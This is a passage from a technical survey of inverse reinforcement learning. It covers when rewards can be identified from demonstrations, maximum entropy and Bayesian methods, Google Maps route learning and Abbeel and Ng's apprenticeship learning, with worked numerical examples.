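| Optimal, with an unknown rule for breaking ties | A larger set, which includes the zero reward | Not even which policies are optimal |

The last two rows differ in how they treat ties. Ng and Russell's test allows the teacher to pick just one of several equally good actions, so the zero reward passes. If the teacher instead takes every optimal action some of the time, any action it never takes must be worse. Each "≥" in the test then becomes ">", which rules out the zero reward.

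A Boltzmann-rational teacher reveals more about its reward than an optimal one, because how often it makes a mistake depends on how much value the mistake loses. In the three-state world with σ = 1, the log-odds of going forward equal the gaps between the Q-values, which are 1.71 in start and 0.81 in the ditch. Dividing by the discount, 0.9, gives V(goal) − V(ditch) = 1.9 and V(start) − V(ditch) = 0.9. If the reward depends only on the state, it equals V(s) minus 0.9 times the value of the state that "forward" leads to. Setting V(ditch) = 8.1 gives the reward (0, 1, 0), and any other choice of V(ditch) adds the same constant to all three rewards. The noisy teacher's behavior therefore determines the reward up to an additive constant, whereas 41 percent of random rewards are consistent with an optimal teacher's behavior in this world.

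*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives the general condition for recovering a state-only reward from the policy of a teacher that follows the soft Q-function. Call two states linked if some state can lead to either of them, depending on the action. When transitions are deterministic, the policy fixes the reward up to a constant if and only if chains of these links connect all the states. The condition fails in a world that alternates between day and night whatever the teacher does. With a discount of 0.9, adding 0.9 to every daytime reward and subtracting 1 from every nighttime reward would leave the policy unchanged, because the changes cancel over each day and the following night.

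If the reward may depend on the action too, the constant is no longer the only freedom. For any function v of the state, the reward

r(s, a) = σ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

produces the teacher's policy π, and v is then its soft value function. A count of unknowns agrees. With three states and two actions there are six rewards to find, but the policy supplies only three independent probabilities. The other three numbers are the values of v. Cao and colleagues put the difficulty down to the fact that each choice mixes an immediate reward with the value of the future, and one policy cannot separate the two.

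More recordings reduce estimation error, but they do not help distinguish between rewards that produce the same behavior. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that, for rewards that are weighted sums of features, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recordings. The paper measures error in the weights by how strongly it affects the fit to the teacher's behavior, so differences that leave the behavior unchanged are not counted.

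### Why the ambiguity is harmless at home and harmful elsewhere

A learner that plans in the environment where it watched the teacher can use any reward consistent with the teacher's behavior under the Boltzmann model. These rewards differ only by potential shaping, which shifts all returns from a state equally, and redistribution, which doesn't change expected rewards. They therefore have the same best policy and rank the other policies in the same order, which matters if the learner's planning is imperfect.

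If the teacher is optimal, a reward that explains its behavior is reliable only for identifying the best policies, and it may misrank the others. Under the earlier reward that penalizes leaving the goal by 100 and other sidesteps by 0.01, sitting in the ditch forever has a return of −0.1, while repeatedly visiting the goal and leaving through the ditch has a return of about −332. Under the true reward, their returns are 0 and about 3.3, so the ranking is reversed. A learner that can't find the best policy might therefore stay in the ditch.

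An inferred reward can fail in a new situation, even though the reason for inferring one was that it should carry over better than a policy does. Written as a function of state and action, the shaped reward from earlier is 9 for going forward in start, −9 for stepping aside in goal, and 0 otherwise. It fits the teacher perfectly in the original world. Suppose the two actions in start are swapped, so that "forward" leads to the ditch and "side" leads to goal. The learner still gets 9 for going forward in start, so its best policy is to fall into the ditch, climb out and repeat, for a return of about 47. It never visits the goal, because the 9 represented the value of reaching the goal but is attached to an action that no longer leads there.

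Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where the rewards rank all policies alike, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. They prove that if the transitions change in even one state, however slightly, some pairs of rewards that explain the teacher equally well are arbitrarily close to distance 1 in the new environment. This holds for both Boltzmann-rational and optimal teachers.

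This can happen when a reward favors an impossible transition. In the three-state world, going forward from start never lands in the ditch, so a feasible reward can assign 1,000 to that outcome. If the outcome happens 1 percent of the time in the new world, each attempt yields 10 on average, and the learner does better by leaving the goal to try again than by staying. If the transitions changed less, a larger reward for that outcome would have the same effect.

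Changing the discount causes a similar problem when the reward has been shaped with a potential. Let Φ be 100 in the ditch and 0 elsewhere, and shape the reward using a discount of 0.9. Stepping from goal into the ditch then earns 1 + 90 = 91, and each further step there earns −10. At a discount of 0.9, those later penalties total 90, leaving the step's original reward of 1. At 0.8 they total only 40, so entering the ditch for good is worth 51, compared with 5 for staying in goal.

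These theorems limit what a learner can guarantee, but a sensible algorithm is unlikely to assign a reward of 1,000 to an event it has never seen. Requiring the reward to depend only on the state rules out redistribution. If the teacher is also Boltzmann-rational and the states are linked, the learner can recover the reward up to an added constant, which doesn't change which behavior is optimal in any environment with the same endless discounted runs. But this requirement assumes that the teacher cares only about states. If a driver dislikes the act of changing lanes, a learner limited to state-only rewards would wrongly attribute that dislike to something about the road.

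### Several environments

Requiring the reward to depend only on the state is not enough to identify it when the teacher is strictly optimal. The reward (1.5, 1, 0) is higher in start than in goal, yet it satisfies both inequalities in the three-state world because nobody can remain in start. In a variant where stepping to the side in start means staying there, a learner with this reward would never leave. If the learner also sees the teacher go forward in the variant, it can add the condition y ≥ x, which rules this reward out. The share of random rewards consistent with all the teacher's observed choices then falls from 41 to 32 percent. Each new environment can narrow the set further, but an optimal teacher's choices alone never determine the scale of its rewards.

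Cao and colleagues show that observing a noisy teacher with the same reward under two sets of transitions, or two discount factors, usually determines the reward up to a constant, even if the reward depends on the action. Each policy gives a formula for the reward that contains one unknown value function. The two formulas must agree for every state and action, so with |S| states and |A| actions there are |S| × |A| equations for 2|S| unknowns. The method fails if the environments are so similar that the equations leave more than a constant undetermined.

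A second discount can distinguish the plain reward from its shaped version. With a discount of 0.9, both produce the same behavior. With a discount of 0.5, a Boltzmann-rational teacher with σ = 1 would go forward in the start state 68 percent of the time under the plain reward and 99.9 percent of the time under the shaped reward, which gives 9 for going forward.

Cao and colleagues tested this on a random problem with ten states and five actions. They gave the learner the teacher's exact policy at a discount of 0.95 and fitted a reward from six random starting points. The fitted rewards reproduced the policy almost perfectly but did not match the true reward. After they added the policy for a discount of 0.25, all six runs recovered the true reward up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller. These exact policies had no sampling error, but estimated policies would, and two environments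 that barely differ would magnify it. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives exact conditions under which two teachers suffice, including when only their discounts differ.

A deadline can take the place of a second environment. With one step left, a noisy teacher's choices depend only on the immediate rewards and any final reward. With more steps left, they also depend on later states. If the reward is the same at every step and the learner knows the final reward, Cao and colleagues show that a long enough run can determine the reward at the other steps up to a constant. In a deterministic world, d + RR′ steps are enough if every state can be reached from the first state within d steps and the first state lies on two loops whose lengths, R and R′, have no common factor. In the three-state world, start lies on a two-step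 loop through the ditch and a three-step loop through goal and the ditch, so 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 steps are enough. The learner must know the teacher's policy for each number of steps remaining, which takes many recordings.

### Letting the learner choose the tasks

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a teacher that has the same hidden reward across many tasks. Each task adds its own reward, which the learner knows, and the teacher acts optimally for the sum. In parking, for example, the task's reward covers getting into the space, and the hidden reward covers things like not boxing in neighboring cars. The hidden reward depends only on the state and lies between −1 and 1. The paper proves that two hidden rewards lead to the same optimal policies in every possible task if and only if they differ by a constant, so the learner can in principle recover the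 hidden reward up to a constant.

If the learner can design the tasks, it can find the reward by binary search. It sets up a world in which the teacher, in each state, can either stay there forever or move to a reference state whose total reward is 0. The teacher stays if the hidden reward plus the task's reward is positive. Suppose one state is a ditch with a hidden reward of −0.3. When the task adds 0 there, the teacher leaves, so the hidden reward is at most 0. When the task adds 0.5, the teacher stays, so the hidden reward is at least −0.5. When the task adds 0.25, the teacher leaves, so the hidden reward is at most −0.25. Each demonstration halves the range for all states at once, so ten demonstrations locate every reward to within 0.001, however many states there are.

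The known task rewards also set the scale of the teacher's reward, which can't be determined from an optimal teacher's choices alone. The earlier paper *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) varies only the transitions. If the learner can choose any transitions, a logarithmic number of experiments again recovers as much of the reward as is theoretically possible. If it must choose from a fixed set of environments, picking the most informative one each time is close to the best strategy.

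Few teachers could act in worlds built to order, so Amin, Jiang and Singh also let the tasks arrive in any order, even a hostile one. The learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that contains every hidden reward still possible, and acts on the reward at its center. If its policy falls short of the best by more than ε, the teacher demonstrates. The demonstration rules out every reward under which the learner's policy would have beaten the teacher's, which cuts the ellipsoid through its center. The learner then fits a smaller ellipsoid around the remaining half. Over any sequence of tasks, the number of such mistakes is at most

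2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε)

where d is the number of unknown rewards, one fewer than the number of states. With ε = 0.01, this allows 76 mistakes with three states but about 164,000 with a hundred. No method can guarantee fewer than the order of d log(1/ε), which grows much more slowly with d, so the gap between the two bounds is wide. If the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, d is the number of features instead, and the guarantee becomes more practical.

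The learner may never identify the hidden reward this way. If the same task keeps coming up, one demonstration is enough for the learner to do it well, and the rest of the ambiguity remains until a different task arrives. The bound limits how often that ambiguity can cause a mistake. The bound relies on someone noticing each mistake and showing the learner what to do instead.

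## Choosing one reward by modeling the teacher's noise

A large set of rewards fits the behavior of a strictly optimal teacher, but if the teacher makes even a few mistakes, the only rewards that fit may be useless. Suppose the teacher in the three-state world almost always goes forward, but once steps to the side in start and once stays in the ditch for an extra step. A strictly optimal teacher takes two different actions in the same state only if they are equally good. The slip in start means that goal and the ditch have the same value, and the extra step in the ditch means that start and the ditch do too. Only a reward that is the same in every state meets both conditions, no matter how many good choices the teacher also made.

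Real recordings contain many such slips. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives two reasons for them. Teachers are imperfect, and the learner's model of the task may leave out things the teacher cares about. A noise model handles both by assigning every action some probability under every reward. The learner can then compare rewards by how probable they make the recordings, which is an ordinary problem in statistics.

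### The least committed distribution over trajectories

Ziebart and colleagues start from the same requirement as apprenticeship learning: the model's feature counts should match the teacher's on average. Usually many distributions over trajectories meet it. Take runs of two actions in the three-state world, with one feature, the number of times the run enters or stays in goal. If the teacher's average is 1.5, all three of these distributions match it:

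| Actions | Count for goal | Distribution A | Distribution B | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| forward, forward | 2 | 50% | 75% | 64% |
| forward, side | 1 | 50% | 0% | 21% |
| side, forward | 0 | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| side, side | 0 | 0% | 25% | 7% |

Distribution B implies that a teacher who slips once always slips again, but the average gives no evidence for this. The principle of maximum entropy avoids such unsupported assumptions by choosing the distribution with the highest entropy, −Σ P log P, which increases as the probability is spread more evenly. The entropies here are 0.69, 0.56 and 0.99.

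The general solution takes three steps:

1. Maximize −Σ P(τ) log P(τ) over all distributions P, subject to Σ P(τ) f(τ) = f̃ and Σ P(τ) = 1. Here f(τ) lists the feature counts of trajectory τ, and f̃ is the teacher's average.
2. Give the constraints multipliers θ and λ and set the derivative with respect to each P(τ) to zero: −log P(τ) − 1 + θ·f(τ) + λ = 0.
3. Solve for P(τ), which gives

P(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ)

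where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f(τ)) over all trajectories. The multipliers now act as reward weights. Trajectories with equal total reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory e times as likely.

To find θ, the learner maximizes the average log probability of the recordings, θ·f̃ − log Z(θ). Its gradient is

f̃ − Σ P(τ) f(τ)

or the teacher's counts minus the model's. In the example, a weight of 0 makes all four trajectories equally likely, for an average count of 0.75. The gradient is then 0.75, so the weight should rise. At a weight of 1.5 the model's average is 1.68, and the weight should fall. The two averages agree at θ = log 3, or about 1.10. The function has a single peak, so the search can't get stuck at a worse one.

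Listing every trajectory is impossible for long runs, since 100 steps with two actions give 2¹⁰⁰ of them. A backward pass computes the same sums one step at a time. In the example, each arrival in goal has a weight of 3 and each arrival elsewhere has a weight of 1. With one action left, the options from goal add up to 3 + 1 = 4 and those from the ditch add up to 1 + 1 = 2. From start, going forward has a weight of 3 × 4 = 12 and stepping to the side has a weight of 1 × 2 = 2. These add up to Z = 14, so the chance of going forward first is 12/14, or about 86 percent. A forward pass then uses these action probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to each state. The learner repeats both passes for every new θ.

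### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers, who covered more than 100,000 miles around Pittsburgh in 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described road types, speeds, lanes and turns. They removed short, looping and noisy trips, trained on a fifth of the remaining trips, and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points.

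| Model | Average share of distance predicted | Trips with at least 90% of distance predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Noise on each action, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The figure of nearly 80 percent is the average overlap in distance, although Rawat and Rust describe it as the share of paths predicted correctly. Only about half of the predicted routes were nearly right from end to end.

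The action-based model uses the Boltzmann formula with the ordinary Q-function. It differs from maximum entropy when roads fork. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. The action-based model splits the probability evenly at the first fork, so the separate route gets 50 percent and the other two get 25 percent each. Maximum entropy gives each route a third, because the shared road's soft Q-value is log 2 higher when two good routes continue from it. Neither split is always right. If the two routes that share a road differ by only a block, a driver may well think of them as one. On the taxi data, maximum entropy did better, but only by one to two percentage points.

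The model can also infer a driver's destination from part of a route. Heading west would be a very inefficient way to reach anywhere in the east, so if the driver heads west, eastern destinations become unlikely by Bayes' theorem.

### Why chance needs a different entropy

On a road map, a turn always leads to the same street. For tasks with random transitions, the 2008 paper multiplies each trajectory's weight by the probabilities of its transitions. It presents this as an approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behavior, and the approximation can be badly wrong in other cases.

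Suppose the teacher can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble that yields 5 with a probability of 10 percent and −5 otherwise. The gamble is worth −4 on average. But its two trajectories have a total weight of 0.1e⁵ + 0.9e⁻⁵ ≈ 14.8, against 1 for the safe action, so the model predicts that the teacher gambles 94 percent of the time. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains that the model makes this error because it treats the teacher as able to secure an unlikely outcome by giving up reward equal to the negative logarithm of its probability. Here the teacher would give up log 10 ≈ 2.3 to win 5, for a net reward of about 2.7, which is more than the safe action's 0.

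The mistake also distorts the inferred reward. A sensible teacher with Boltzmann noise at σ = 1 would gamble only 1.8 percent of the time. A learner that knows the loss is −5 but uses the wrong model would have to infer that the win is worth −2.1 instead of 5 to explain that rate.

The cause is that the entropy of a whole run has two parts:

Σₜ E[−log p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)] + Σₜ E[−log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

The first part comes from the environment, and maximizing it favors actions with unpredictable results. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) maximizes only the second part, the causal entropy, which at each step depends only on what the teacher could know at the time. With the same constraint on feature counts, the solution is the Boltzmann-rational teacher with the soft Q-function and σ = 1, whose reward is the sum of the features weighted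 by θ. The learner now averages over chance outcomes before taking the exponential, so the gamble gets a weight of e⁻⁴. The gradient is still the teacher's feature counts minus the model's. If transitions are deterministic, the first part of the entropy is zero and the two methods agree, so the flaw doesn't affect the taxi results.

The 2010 paper also proves that this predictor has the smallest worst-case log loss of any predictor of the teacher's actions, given the feature counts. In a test on a simulated helicopter, the teacher was a hovering controller with noise added to its actions, and the learner saw five 100-step runs. A maximum-margin method learned a poor controller because no cost function made the noisy flights optimal. Maximum causal entropy learned a cost whose optimal controller did better than the demonstrations. For the quadratic costs in this test, the paper shows that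 such a controller always does at least as well as the teacher.

### Keeping a distribution over rewards

Maximum entropy methods return one set of weights. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead compute a probability for every reward:

P(r | recordings) ∝ P(r) × Πₜ exp(Q_r(sₜ, aₜ)/σ) / Σ_a exp(Q_r(sₜ, a)/σ)

P(r) is the prior, the plausibility of each reward before the learner saw any recordings. The product is the likelihood, the probability of the recorded actions if r is the teacher's reward. Q_r is the ordinary optimal Q-function for r. The result is the posterior.

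Suppose a teacher in the three-state world goes forward in 17 of 20 visits to start and goal, falls into the ditch three times and climbs straight out each time. The learner considers three rewards equally plausible at first and takes σ to be 1:

| Reward | Chance of forward in start and goal | Chance of forward in the ditch | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per step in goal | 85% | 69% | 73% |
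| −1 per step in the ditch | 71% | 71% | 27% |
| 0 everywhere | 50% | 50% | 0.1% |

The zero reward, which Ng and Russell's test allows, is almost ruled out here because it makes such consistent behavior a coincidence.

Going forward is the best action under both of the other rewards, so a single estimate is enough in this world. The posterior matters when the learner goes somewhere new. Suppose it starts in a safe resting place worth 0 and can move to goal in one step by giving up some reward. Under the most probable reward, moving is worth 9. Averaged over the posterior, moving is worth only about 6.5, because the teacher may not care about goal at all. If the learner had to give up 8 to move, it would move if it used the single estimate but stay if it used the posterior.

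Ramachandran and Amir prove that planning with the posterior's average reward gives the policy with the best expected performance. A policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, so its average value over the posterior equals its value under the average reward. A learner guarding against the worst case needs the whole distribution, because the average doesn't show how much the candidate rewards differ.

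The prior can add knowledge that the recordings lack. A Laplace prior favors rewards that are near zero in most states, and the most probable reward under it is the one that Ng and Russell's linear program picks. For adventure games, Ramachandran and Amir used a prior that relates the rewards of neighboring states. The prior's influence never fully disappears, because two rewards that predict the same choices keep the relative odds the prior gave them, no matter how many recordings are added.

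In experiments on random worlds with 10 to 1,000 states, the Bayesian method recovered rewards and policies more accurately than Ng and Russell's method. The teachers had either stopped learning early or planned only a limited number of steps ahead, which favored a method that allows for mistakes.

The posterior is hard to compute because it has no simple formula, so the method samples rewards with a random walk that visits each region of the reward space in proportion to its probability. Each step changes the reward slightly and updates the previous best policy instead of solving the task again. The paper proves that the walk converges quickly under a uniform prior, but only if rewards are at most of order 1/N in a world with N states. At a fixed noise level, smaller rewards imply a more random teacher, so this bound can change the answer, although the paper argues that it is harmless because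 the rewards can be rescaled afterward. As of 2022, Gleave and Toyer knew of Bayesian inverse RL being used only in relatively simple environments, while methods based on causal entropy had been applied to simulated robots with continuous movements.

### The same model in economics

Economists reach the causal-entropy policy without mentioning entropy. In the dynamic discrete choice models that Rawat and Rust survey, the teacher's unrecorded considerations are private rewards ε(a), and the teacher picks the action with the largest Q(s, a) + ε(a). Independent Gumbel rewards with scale σ and mean zero lead to the Boltzmann formula, as before, and to two more results:

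- The expected value of the best choice is σ log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/σ), the soft value.
- When the teacher picks action a, its private reward for a averages −σ log π(a | s).

The last result explains the entropy bonus. Suppose σ is 1 and going forward is worth 1.71 more than stepping to the side, so the teacher goes forward 85 percent of the time. When it steps to the side, its private reward for that choice averages 1.88, enough to make up the difference. When it goes forward, its private reward averages only 0.17. The average over all choices is 0.43, which is the entropy of the policy. The bonus one field gives for randomness therefore equals the expected private reward in the other field's model.

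The two models can still lead a learner to act differently. If the sidesteps were mistakes, the learner should plan with the inferred reward and leave out the randomness, as in the helicopter test. If the teacher had good reasons for them, leaving them out loses something the teacher valued. The recordings can't show which is true, because both models predict the same behavior.

Both also inherit the assumption that the noise is independent from one step to the next. This assumption fails when, for example, a driver avoids a street all week because of roadworks missing from the map. Rawat and Rust call the assumption restrictive and attribute it to computational convenience.

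Economics also has a method that avoids solving the task for every trial reward. Hotz and Miller (1993) first estimate the teacher's choice probabilities directly from the recordings. If the reward is a weighted sum of K features, solving K + 1 systems of linear equations gives the future feature totals and the future private rewards from these probabilities and the transitions. Fitting the weights is then an ordinary regression for choices. Errors in the first stage make the estimate less precise, but repeating the procedure with updated choice probabilities can remove this loss of precision.

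### Separating skill from luck

Two ways of fitting a reward have appeared so far. Maximum likelihood makes the recorded actions as probable as possible. Matching feature counts is the same as solving the problem

min over r, max over π of [ return of π under r + σ × entropy of π − teacher's recorded return under r ]

This is min-max inverse RL, which also underlies adversarial training. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show exactly when the two agree.

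Their argument rests on splitting up the return of a single run. For a finite run without discounting, the soft policy π and its soft value V satisfy

σ log π(aₜ | sₜ) = r(sₜ, aₜ) + E[V(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ, aₜ] − V(sₜ)

Let δₜ = V(sₜ₊₁) − E[V(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ, aₜ], which measures how lucky the transition was. Adding up the steps cancels the values in between and leaves

−σ Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ) = J(r) − Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) + Σₜ δₜ

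J(r) is the highest possible expected return under r, including the entropy bonus, and the last sum also includes the luck of the starting state. The left side is the likelihood loss, and J(r) minus the recorded return, on the right, is the min-max loss. The two losses differ only by luck, which averages to zero over all the runs a teacher might produce, so with unlimited recordings the same rewards minimize both. If the transitions and the starting state are fixed, luck is zero in every run, and the losses are also equal on any finite set of recordings.

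With random transitions and few recordings, maximum likelihood and the min-max method can disagree completely. Suppose a gamble wins one time in ten, a win has unknown value, and everything else is worth 0. In five recordings, the teacher gambles once and happens to win. Maximum likelihood fits the teacher's choices, and with σ = 1, gambling a fifth of the time implies that a win is worth about −14. The min-max method tries to match the observed win rate of 20 percent. Even a teacher that always gambled would win only 10 percent of the time, so the estimated value of a win grows without limit. With thousands of recordings of a teacher that gambles a fifth of the time, the win rate would settle near 2 percent and both methods would give about −14.

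Maximum likelihood does better in this example, but with random transitions its loss can have several local minima, and a search may end in the wrong one. The min-max loss avoids this problem because it remains convex. It is still an open question whether some method can combine the statistical advantage of maximum likelihood with efficient computation.

### How fast the error falls

Earlier analyses of min-max inverse RL bounded the excess loss at order 1/√n for n recordings, so cutting the bound to a tenth required a hundred times as many recordings. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a 1/n rate for weighted sums of features, which also applies to this loss. Under that rate, the same method needs only ten times as many recordings.

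The improvement comes from the loss being roughly quadratic near its minimum. With n recordings, the estimated feature counts are off by about 1/√n, which shifts the best weights by a similar amount. This raises the loss by only about the square of that shift, or 1/n. The main technical step is to show that the loss's curvature doesn't change abruptly near the minimum. In the example with two actions, 100 recordings determine the weight of 1.10 to within about 0.14, and the excess log loss averages about 0.005.

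In the simplest case, with deterministic transitions and a teacher that fits the model, the squared error in the weights is of order σd/n, where d is the number of features. No estimator can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. The upper bound on the loss also holds for teachers that don't fit the model, but it then includes the error of the best available reward. The bound requires enough recordings to reach the region where the bowl shape holds, and every feature weight must affect behavior.

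Behavioral cloning achieves the same rate when a policy has d parameters of a similar kind. The statistical case for inverse RL therefore depends on the reward being simpler than the policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report no experiments, so it is still unknown how much of this carries over to practical problems.

### Routes in Google Maps

In route planning, the reward is simple but the policy is complicated, because the best turn at an intersection depends on the destination. A policy table needs an entry for every combination of turn and destination, while a reward table needs only one entry per turn. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a model that learns rewards for a road network with 200 million states. Its final training run took 1.4 GPU-years. The learned rewards go into a database, and an ordinary search algorithm uses them to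 find the best route for each request.

The system's algorithm combines the methods in this section. Computing the soft values for a whole route is slow, so the algorithm models a noisy driver for the next H steps and assumes the driver takes the best route after that. With H = 0, it becomes a maximum-margin method. With H = 1, it becomes a version of Bayesian inverse RL that returns only the most probable reward, and with no limit on H, it becomes maximum entropy inverse RL. Setting H to 10 gave the most accurate routes, and training was 70 percent faster than with maximum entropy. The paper suggests that people may also weigh nearby alternatives carefully and approximate the rest.

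Rawat and Rust cite a gain of 16 to 24 percent in global route quality, which is the share of trips where the recommended route exactly matches the one the driver took. The gains are relative to a system with hand-tuned penalties. For driving, exact matches rose from 42.8 to 49.6 percent of trips worldwide, a gain of 16 percent. The 24 percent gain is for mopeds and other two-wheelers, where matches rose from 44.8 to 55.6 percent, but only in nine test cities. The paper they cite has no worldwide result for two-wheelers.

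Little of this gain came from the choice of noise model. For driving trips in the nine cities, the new algorithm matched 50.3 percent of trips, maximum entropy 50.1 percent, and the best maximum-margin version 48.5 percent. Giving each road segment its own adjustment mattered more, since the new algorithm matched only 46.3 percent without those adjustments.

Almost all of the 360 million parameters are such adjustments, and some of them correct errors in the map rather than describe what drivers want. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the system learned a large reward that canceled the error. That reward is useful for trips through Nottingham but would not apply to another street.

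People made the trips while using the app's navigation. They saw a suggested route, so their choices probably reflect Google's earlier recommendations as well as their own preferences.

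## Recovering a policy by way of an inferred reward

Google Maps learns rewards only to give its users good routes. To produce good behavior, a learner doesn't have to work out which of the many rewards that fit the demonstrations is the teacher's. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm for apprenticeship learning takes advantage of this.

The learner can compute the best policy for any reward, and it has a list φ(s) of k state features, each between 0 and 1. It assumes that the teacher's reward is a weighted sum of these features, w·φ(s), with unknown weights w. The algorithm uses much the same loop as Ng and Russell's method for recordings, but it maximizes the teacher's smallest lead instead of the total lead, and it has a rule for when to stop:

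1. Estimate the teacher's feature expectations, μ_T, from the recordings.
2. Start a list of policies with any policy, and compute its feature expectations.
3. Find the weights, of length at most 1, that maximize the teacher's smallest lead over the policies on the list: t = max over w, min over j of w·(μ_T − μ(πⱼ)).
4. If t is at most ε, stop.
5. Otherwise, compute the best policy for the reward w·φ(s), add it to the list and return to step 3.

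Suppose the features in the three-state world are "in goal" and "in ditch". The teacher's feature expectations are (9, 0). If the first policy on the list always steps to the side, its feature expectations are (0, 9). The difference is (9, −9), so the first weights are about (0.71, −0.71), which reward the goal and penalize the ditch. The best policy for this reward goes forward everywhere and matches the teacher's (9, 0). The teacher's smallest lead is now zero, so the algorithm stops.

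The resulting policy also climbs out of the ditch, which the recordings never show, because the inferred reward penalizes the ditch and "forward" leads out of it in the learner's model of the environment. But the algorithm doesn't guarantee this, since a policy that stays in the ditch once it falls in also has feature expectations of (9, 0) from start and would pass the same test.

### Why matching is enough

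The return of any policy π is w·μ(π), where w now stands for the teacher's true weights. Suppose the absolute values of these weights add up to at most 1, and the learner's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the teacher's. Then the difference between their returns is

|w·μ_T − w·μ(π)| = |w·(μ_T − μ(π))|
≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ_T − μ(π)‖
≤ 1 × ε

The second line follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the third uses ‖w‖ ≤ 1. The argument works for every such w, so the learner doesn't have to find the true weights. In the example, the algorithm stopped with weights of (0.71, −0.71), although the true weights are (1, 0).

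When the algorithm stops, some policy on its list earns at least the teacher's return minus ε, whatever the true weights are. Which policy does so can depend on the weights, so no single policy on the list has to match the teacher. The designer can test the policies and pick one. Alternatively, the learner can find the mixture of policies whose average feature expectations are closest to the teacher's and draw one policy from it at the start of each run.

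These two options can give very different results if the teacher is mediocre. Suppose the teacher always goes forward in half of its runs and always steps to the side in the other half, so its feature expectations are (4.5, 4.5). The algorithm starts from "always side", adds "always forward" and stops. An even mixture of the two matches the teacher exactly and spends half of its runs in the ditch. A designer who tested both policies would pick "always forward", which earns twice as much as the mixture under the true reward.

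### How many rounds and recordings it takes

Abbeel and Ng prove that the algorithm stops after a number of rounds of at most order

k/((1 − γ)²ε²) × log(k/((1 − γ)ε))

The projection method, a simpler version of the algorithm, shows why each round makes progress. It keeps the best mixture of policies so far and sets the weights to the teacher's feature expectations minus the mixture's. The best policy for these weights has feature expectations at least as far in that direction as the teacher's, so adding the right amount of this policy always brings the mixture closer to the teacher.

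To end within ε of the teacher's return with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

recordings. Neither bound depends on the number of states. The second is very cautious, though. With 64 features, a δ of 0.05 and an ε equal to 5 percent of the largest possible return, it asks for about 400,000 recordings. If the true reward is not quite a weighted sum of the features, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest error in any state.

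### Gridworlds and driving styles

Abbeel and Ng first tested the algorithm on grids of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions. Each region had a 10 percent chance of carrying a reward, and each move had a 30 percent chance of going in a random direction. The features indicated which region a cell was in. With only a few recordings, the learner came close to the teacher's performance, while three methods of direct copying needed far more recordings or never reached that level. One of them repeated the teacher's action in every state it had seen and acted at random elsewhere. The other two used one rule for each region, which was too crude to match the teacher. Apprenticeship learning had an advantage in this comparison because it was given the exact transition probabilities, which the copying methods did not use.

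In the second test, one of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately dangerous. The car traveled faster than the traffic, so avoiding a collision sometimes required driving off the road. The 15 features recorded the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds per style, and the researchers picked a policy by inspection.

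| Style | Time in collision, teacher | Time in collision, learner | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.234 |
| Right lane, leave the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Off the road, return to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignore other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.009 |

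The learner reproduced every style recognizably, though not exactly. The driver who tried to hit cars spent 47 percent of the time in the middle lane, and the learner only 32 percent. The weights on collisions make sense, including the one near zero for the driver who ignored other cars, but the theory doesn't guarantee sensible weights. Nobody had written down a true reward for any style, so the test could not measure how much return the learner lost.

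### Rewards as classifiers

In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital, Paul Christiano argues that this algorithm is a form of imitation, even though it uses rewards. The weights in step 3 work as a classifier that separates the teacher's policy from all the learner's policies so far. In step 5, the learner looks for a policy that the classifier would classify as the teacher's. If the classifier were trained against only the learner's latest policy, the learner could cycle through the same policies forever.

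The mixture that matches the teacher can never do better than the teacher, and it copies every quirk that the features can measure. Christiano concludes that this is true of the method in general, but it isn't true of every policy on the list, since "always forward" beat the mediocre teacher in the example above.

The classifier can also mislead a learner that is less capable than the teacher. Suppose a person playing a video game sometimes collects a star, and the learner cannot learn how. The classifier may then use star collection to tell the person's play from the learner's. A learner that tries to collect stars may score very few points, even if it could have matched the person's score by other means. Abbeel and Ng rule this out by assuming that the learner can always find the best policy. Christiano proposes that the teacher inspect the classifier and change the demonstrations, in this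 case by no longer collecting stars.

### A game the learner can win

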